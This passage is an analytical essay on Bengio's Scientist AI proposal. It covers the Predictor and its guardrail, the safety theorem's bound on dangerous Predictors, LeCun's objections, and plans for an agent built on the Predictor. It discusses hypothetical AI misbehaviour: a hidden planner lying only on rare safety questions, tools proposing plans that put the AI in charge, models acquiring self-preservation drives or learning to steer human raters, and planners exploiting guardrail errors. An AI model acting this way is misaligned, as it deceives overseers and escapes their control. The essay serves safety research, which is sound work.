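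The scaffold also has a guardrail. Before releasing an answer, it uses the Predictor to estimate how likely some specified harm is if the answer is released and if it isn't. It compares the two estimates in log-odds, the logarithm of the odds. An answer that raises the chance of harm from 1% to 1.5% raises the log-odds by about 0.41, so a scaffold with a threshold of 0.3 would withhold it.

### What the safety theorem proves

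If training reached the exact posteriors, the system would be safe as long as the guardrail works when given honest probabilities. A real Predictor will always contain errors, and the theorem is about whether those errors are likely to be dangerous. A Predictor counts as dangerous if releasing its answers would raise the odds of the specified harm by more than an acceptable amount, even with the guardrail on.

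The proof sorts Predictors into groups with roughly the same training score. Let *R* be the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any group before training, when the networks are still random. Let *C* be the most by which training can multiply a group's share. Then:

chance that training produces a dangerous Predictor ≤ *C* × *R*

Suppose *C* is 1,000. If *R* is one in a billion, the chance is at most one in a million. If *R* is one in a thousand, the limit is 1, which is uninformative because no probability can exceed 1.

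The proof is short, because no group's share can exceed *C* × *R*, so the average can't either. The hard part is showing that *R* and *C* are small, which Bengio and colleagues don't prove. They argue that *C* should be small because training doesn't reward danger, so it could favour dangerous Predictors only by accident.

They argue that *R* is small because serious harm takes many coordinated mistakes. They imagine a Predictor that checks the replies of a mental-health chatbot. Severely harming 100 healthy users might require it to approve 100 harmful replies to each. If 1% of equally accurate Predictors make any particular one of these 10,000 mistakes, and the mistakes are independent, the share that makes all of them is 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. They call this number illustrative and note that the theorem doesn't assume independence.

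The number could be much larger, though, if the mistakes are not close to independent. Suppose 1% of equally accurate Predictors underrate the harm in anything written in a soothing tone. That one fault could cause all 10,000 mistakes, and *R* would then be at least 1%. Such a Predictor makes the same error every time without having a hidden goal, and what we know of neural networks gives us little reason to think that such shared faults are rare.

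An appendix gives a geometric argument for rarity. If a Predictor's errors were spread at random over a trillion possible questions, and the harm depended on 10,000 of them, those questions would on average account for a hundred-millionth of the total squared error. According to the appendix, the argument can fail if the harmful errors lie along directions in which equally accurate networks commonly differ. The soothing tone could be one such direction.

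The assumption that *R* is small is easier to refute than to confirm. Bengio and colleagues suggest searching for dangerous Predictors among those with similar scores. Finding many would refute the assumption, but finding none would prove little, because a search can miss them.

The guardrail needs a separate assumption because it judges one answer at a time. If each of 10,000 answers multiplies the odds of harm by 1.001, no single answer looks worrying, but together they multiply the odds by about 22,000, which turns a one-in-a-million chance into about 2%. The authors therefore have to either assume that an honest guardrail would keep the total risk acceptable or set a limit on total risk that each answer counts toward.

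### Where the objections belong on the map

The most direct objection to the classification is that training for accuracy may produce an agent. Predicting a war or a market well may require a planner inside the network, which could acquire goals of its own. Bengio and colleagues answer that predicting what agents do is different from being an agent. A planner inside the Predictor could cause the harm in question only by making the answers wrong in a coordinated way. Those wrong answers count as errors in training, and few Predictors with the same score should have that pattern of errors.

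This answer is good if the planner lies often, but weaker if it lies only when it matters. The paper requires training to give some weight to questions about safety. Suppose that weight is 1%, and the Predictor lies on one in 10,000 of those questions. Then only a millionth of the training weight falls on questions where it lies, so the lies might hardly change its score. The case for safety would then depend almost entirely on such Predictors being rare.

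Asking the Predictor what it is doing would help only if the answer reflected everything it had learned. Bengio says the system may withhold knowledge but won't lie. In the 2026 paper, the Predictor explains its predictions in ordinary sentences, each with its own probability, so a false explanation should conflict with other answers. But the authors concede that a network could hold beliefs it can't put into words.

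The objection that plans can be dangerous without an agent raises *b* without changing the classification. According to *Tools want to become agents*, someone who asks a tool for the best way to reach a goal should expect a plan that makes good use of every available resource. The most useful resource may be the AI itself. A hospital that asks how to shorten its waiting lists might therefore get a plan that begins by putting the AI in charge of admissions. The tool can score this plan highest without wanting to be in charge.

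Scientist AI has a partial defence, because the Predictor evaluates statements and doesn't search for plans. If the scaffold gets a plan from another system, the guardrail can assess what would happen if someone carried it out. But the guardrail will flag the plan only if it is likely to cause one of the specified harms. The theorem doesn't cover people who misuse an honest answer.

A third group of critics doubts that a pure predictor could do science. *Some Thoughts on Bengio’s Scientist AI* argues that AIs learn new causal models through reinforcement learning, which means by acting, while Bengio's plan relies on associations in data. Associations can indeed mislead. If doctors give a drug mainly to their sickest patients, the records may make the drug look deadly, and more records of the same kind won't correct this. To learn the drug's real effect, someone has to give it to patients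 chosen at random.

The Predictor doesn't have to run experiments itself. It can learn from other people's experiments, and the paper requires it to answer questions about what would happen if a person intervened. The scaffold or a human can run new experiments and add the results to the next dataset. If a learned component chooses which tools to use, the authors want its success to depend only on making the Predictor more accurate. That component would still choose actions for their effects, and it might learn to control things because that is the easiest way to predict them.

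If this objection is right, Scientist AI may be safe but too slow to replace agents, which leads back to Gwern's argument. The objection doesn't show that Scientist AI is an agent.

The same essay warns that training on human data brings back the malicious characters that language models can play. Bengio's labels address this by recording a villain's threat in the data as something the villain said. It is hard to judge whether the labels work, because the step that would relabel most of human writing exists only as a list of requirements. The authors don't want to start from an existing language model, although they think retraining one this way could provide useful evidence.

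### LeCun's objection to an AI without goals

Bengio spoke about his proposal at the AI Impact Summit in Delhi in February 2026. The blog entry *AI Development As Acceleration Stresses Institutional Wisdom* (2026) reproduces a post in which LeCun attacked it. As LeCun describes it, Bengio wants AI systems to make predictions without any goal. "I don't think any system can do anything useful without an objective," LeCun wrote. He recommended "the exact opposite", systems that can do nothing except fulfil the goals people give them, within guardrails.

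Bengio answers that he opposes only implicit and uncontrolled goals. He told the podcast host Rob Wiblin in April that his guarantee concerns an AI doing something bad "of its own accord, because of implicit goals or uncontrolled goals". The July paper also identifies goal-directed behaviour that the designers never specified as the problem.

Chalmers's method of banning the disputed word works well here. If we avoid "goal" and "objective", we can ask what the Predictor contains. It has a score that training is meant to improve. World Economic Forum (2026) quotes Bengio as saying that his systems would have no "other objectives besides being truthful", which still leaves them one objective. But the Predictor should have no preference about what happens after it answers.

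If LeCun's "objective" includes a training score, his statement is true but doesn't contradict Bengio. If it means a preference about what happens in the world, weather forecasts are a counterexample, because they are useful even though the program that makes them has no preference about whether it rains.

LeCun criticized one component of Bengio's plan as if it were the whole plan. His reading was somewhat understandable, because Fortune (2026) had reported in January that Scientist AI would have no goals of its own. But Fortune also reported that Bengio wanted to build more capable systems on top of the honest predictor.

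LeCun and Bengio both believe language models are unsafe, but they also seem to disagree about why. LeCun says that these models have no objectives and merely emulate the people who wrote their training text. Bengio and colleagues say that the models learn to imitate human drives, such as self-preservation. We would expect much the same behaviour under either description. But Bengio's team also blames training on people's ratings, which rewards answers for their effect on the rater and so teaches models to steer people. Researchers can test this disagreement by giving models more of this training. If LeCun really thinks that language models have no objectives, he should expect them to become better mimics, while Bengio should expect them to pursue outcomes more persistently.

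LeCun's and Bengio's designs are more alike than "the exact opposite" suggests. Both men want people to write down the goals. LeCun's machine combines prediction with a task and guardrails, and Bengio's full system would divide the same work between the Predictor and the scaffold.

Most of the exchange was therefore about words, but this obscures a substantive question about the part of the system that recognises harm. LeCun says that his system must obey its guardrails "by construction". That guarantees only that it will reject plans the guardrails recognise as forbidden, and Byrnes worried about the harmful plans they would miss. Bengio's remedy is a separately trained Predictor that estimates the harm and is never rewarded in training for getting a plan approved. The post and the interview don't show whether LeCun would consider that precaution necessary.

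### An agent built from the predictor

Bengio told Wiblin that he could have explained his idea better. He had concentrated on predictors without goals, although the world wants and is building agents. He now plans to turn the Predictor into an agent. A program would query it for the probability that each possible action would achieve the user's goal while also meeting a safety goal, then choose an action based on the answers. Bengio also intends to modify the training, and expects to prove the same kind of guarantee for the result.

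Part of the plan appeared earlier in *AI Catastrophic Risks & Scientist AI Solution* (Bengio, 2025), which described AI without agency as a possible first step towards safe agents. If the plan works, it answers much of Gwern's objection, because people who want agents could have safe ones, though they would still have to choose them over unsafe ones. LawZero, Bengio's non-profit, has raised about $35 million, but a full-scale version would cost billions. Bengio thinks the leading companies are too afraid of falling behind to try a different approach.

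The finished system would be an agent, because it would choose actions for their expected effects. Bengio could no longer reject the argument by denying the classification. He would have to argue that the general claim doesn't hold for agents of this type, because people wrote their goals and an honest Predictor checks their actions.

The theorem doesn't establish that. Bengio and colleagues exclude agents built on the Predictor from its scope, and they warn that training the Predictor by letting it act and learn from the results would bring back the pressure they want to remove. The modified training therefore needs its own proof.

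An agent also needs a more accurate Predictor, because its search for good plans can turn up the Predictor's errors, as it could in LeCun's machine. Suppose the Predictor mistakes one in 10,000 harmful plans for a safe one. A program that considers ten harmful plans will almost certainly reject them all. A program that considers a million will let about 100 through, and if ruthless plans tend to work better, one of those may get the highest score without any part of the system lying.

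Exact posteriors would largely avoid the problem because they would already account for the chance that an attractive plan is harmful, but the real Predictor only approximates them. The paper accepts that any Predictor with limited training may be overconfident on some rare questions, and treats their rarity as reassuring. That is reasonable when people ask the questions, but much less so when a planner does.

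Gaps in the definition of harm would matter more for an agent than for a system that answers questions, because an agent would look for ways to reach its goal that the definition permits. Bengio and colleagues write that defining harm well enough to withstand optimisation would "arguably already solve the alignment problem". They don't need a perfect definition for a system that answers questions, since the definition affects only the guardrail and the analysis.

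Refusing is also harder for an agent. The Predictor can withhold an answer, and the theorem treats that as the cautious choice. But an agent halfway through landing an aircraft can't just stop, so someone has to design a safe fallback for every such situation.
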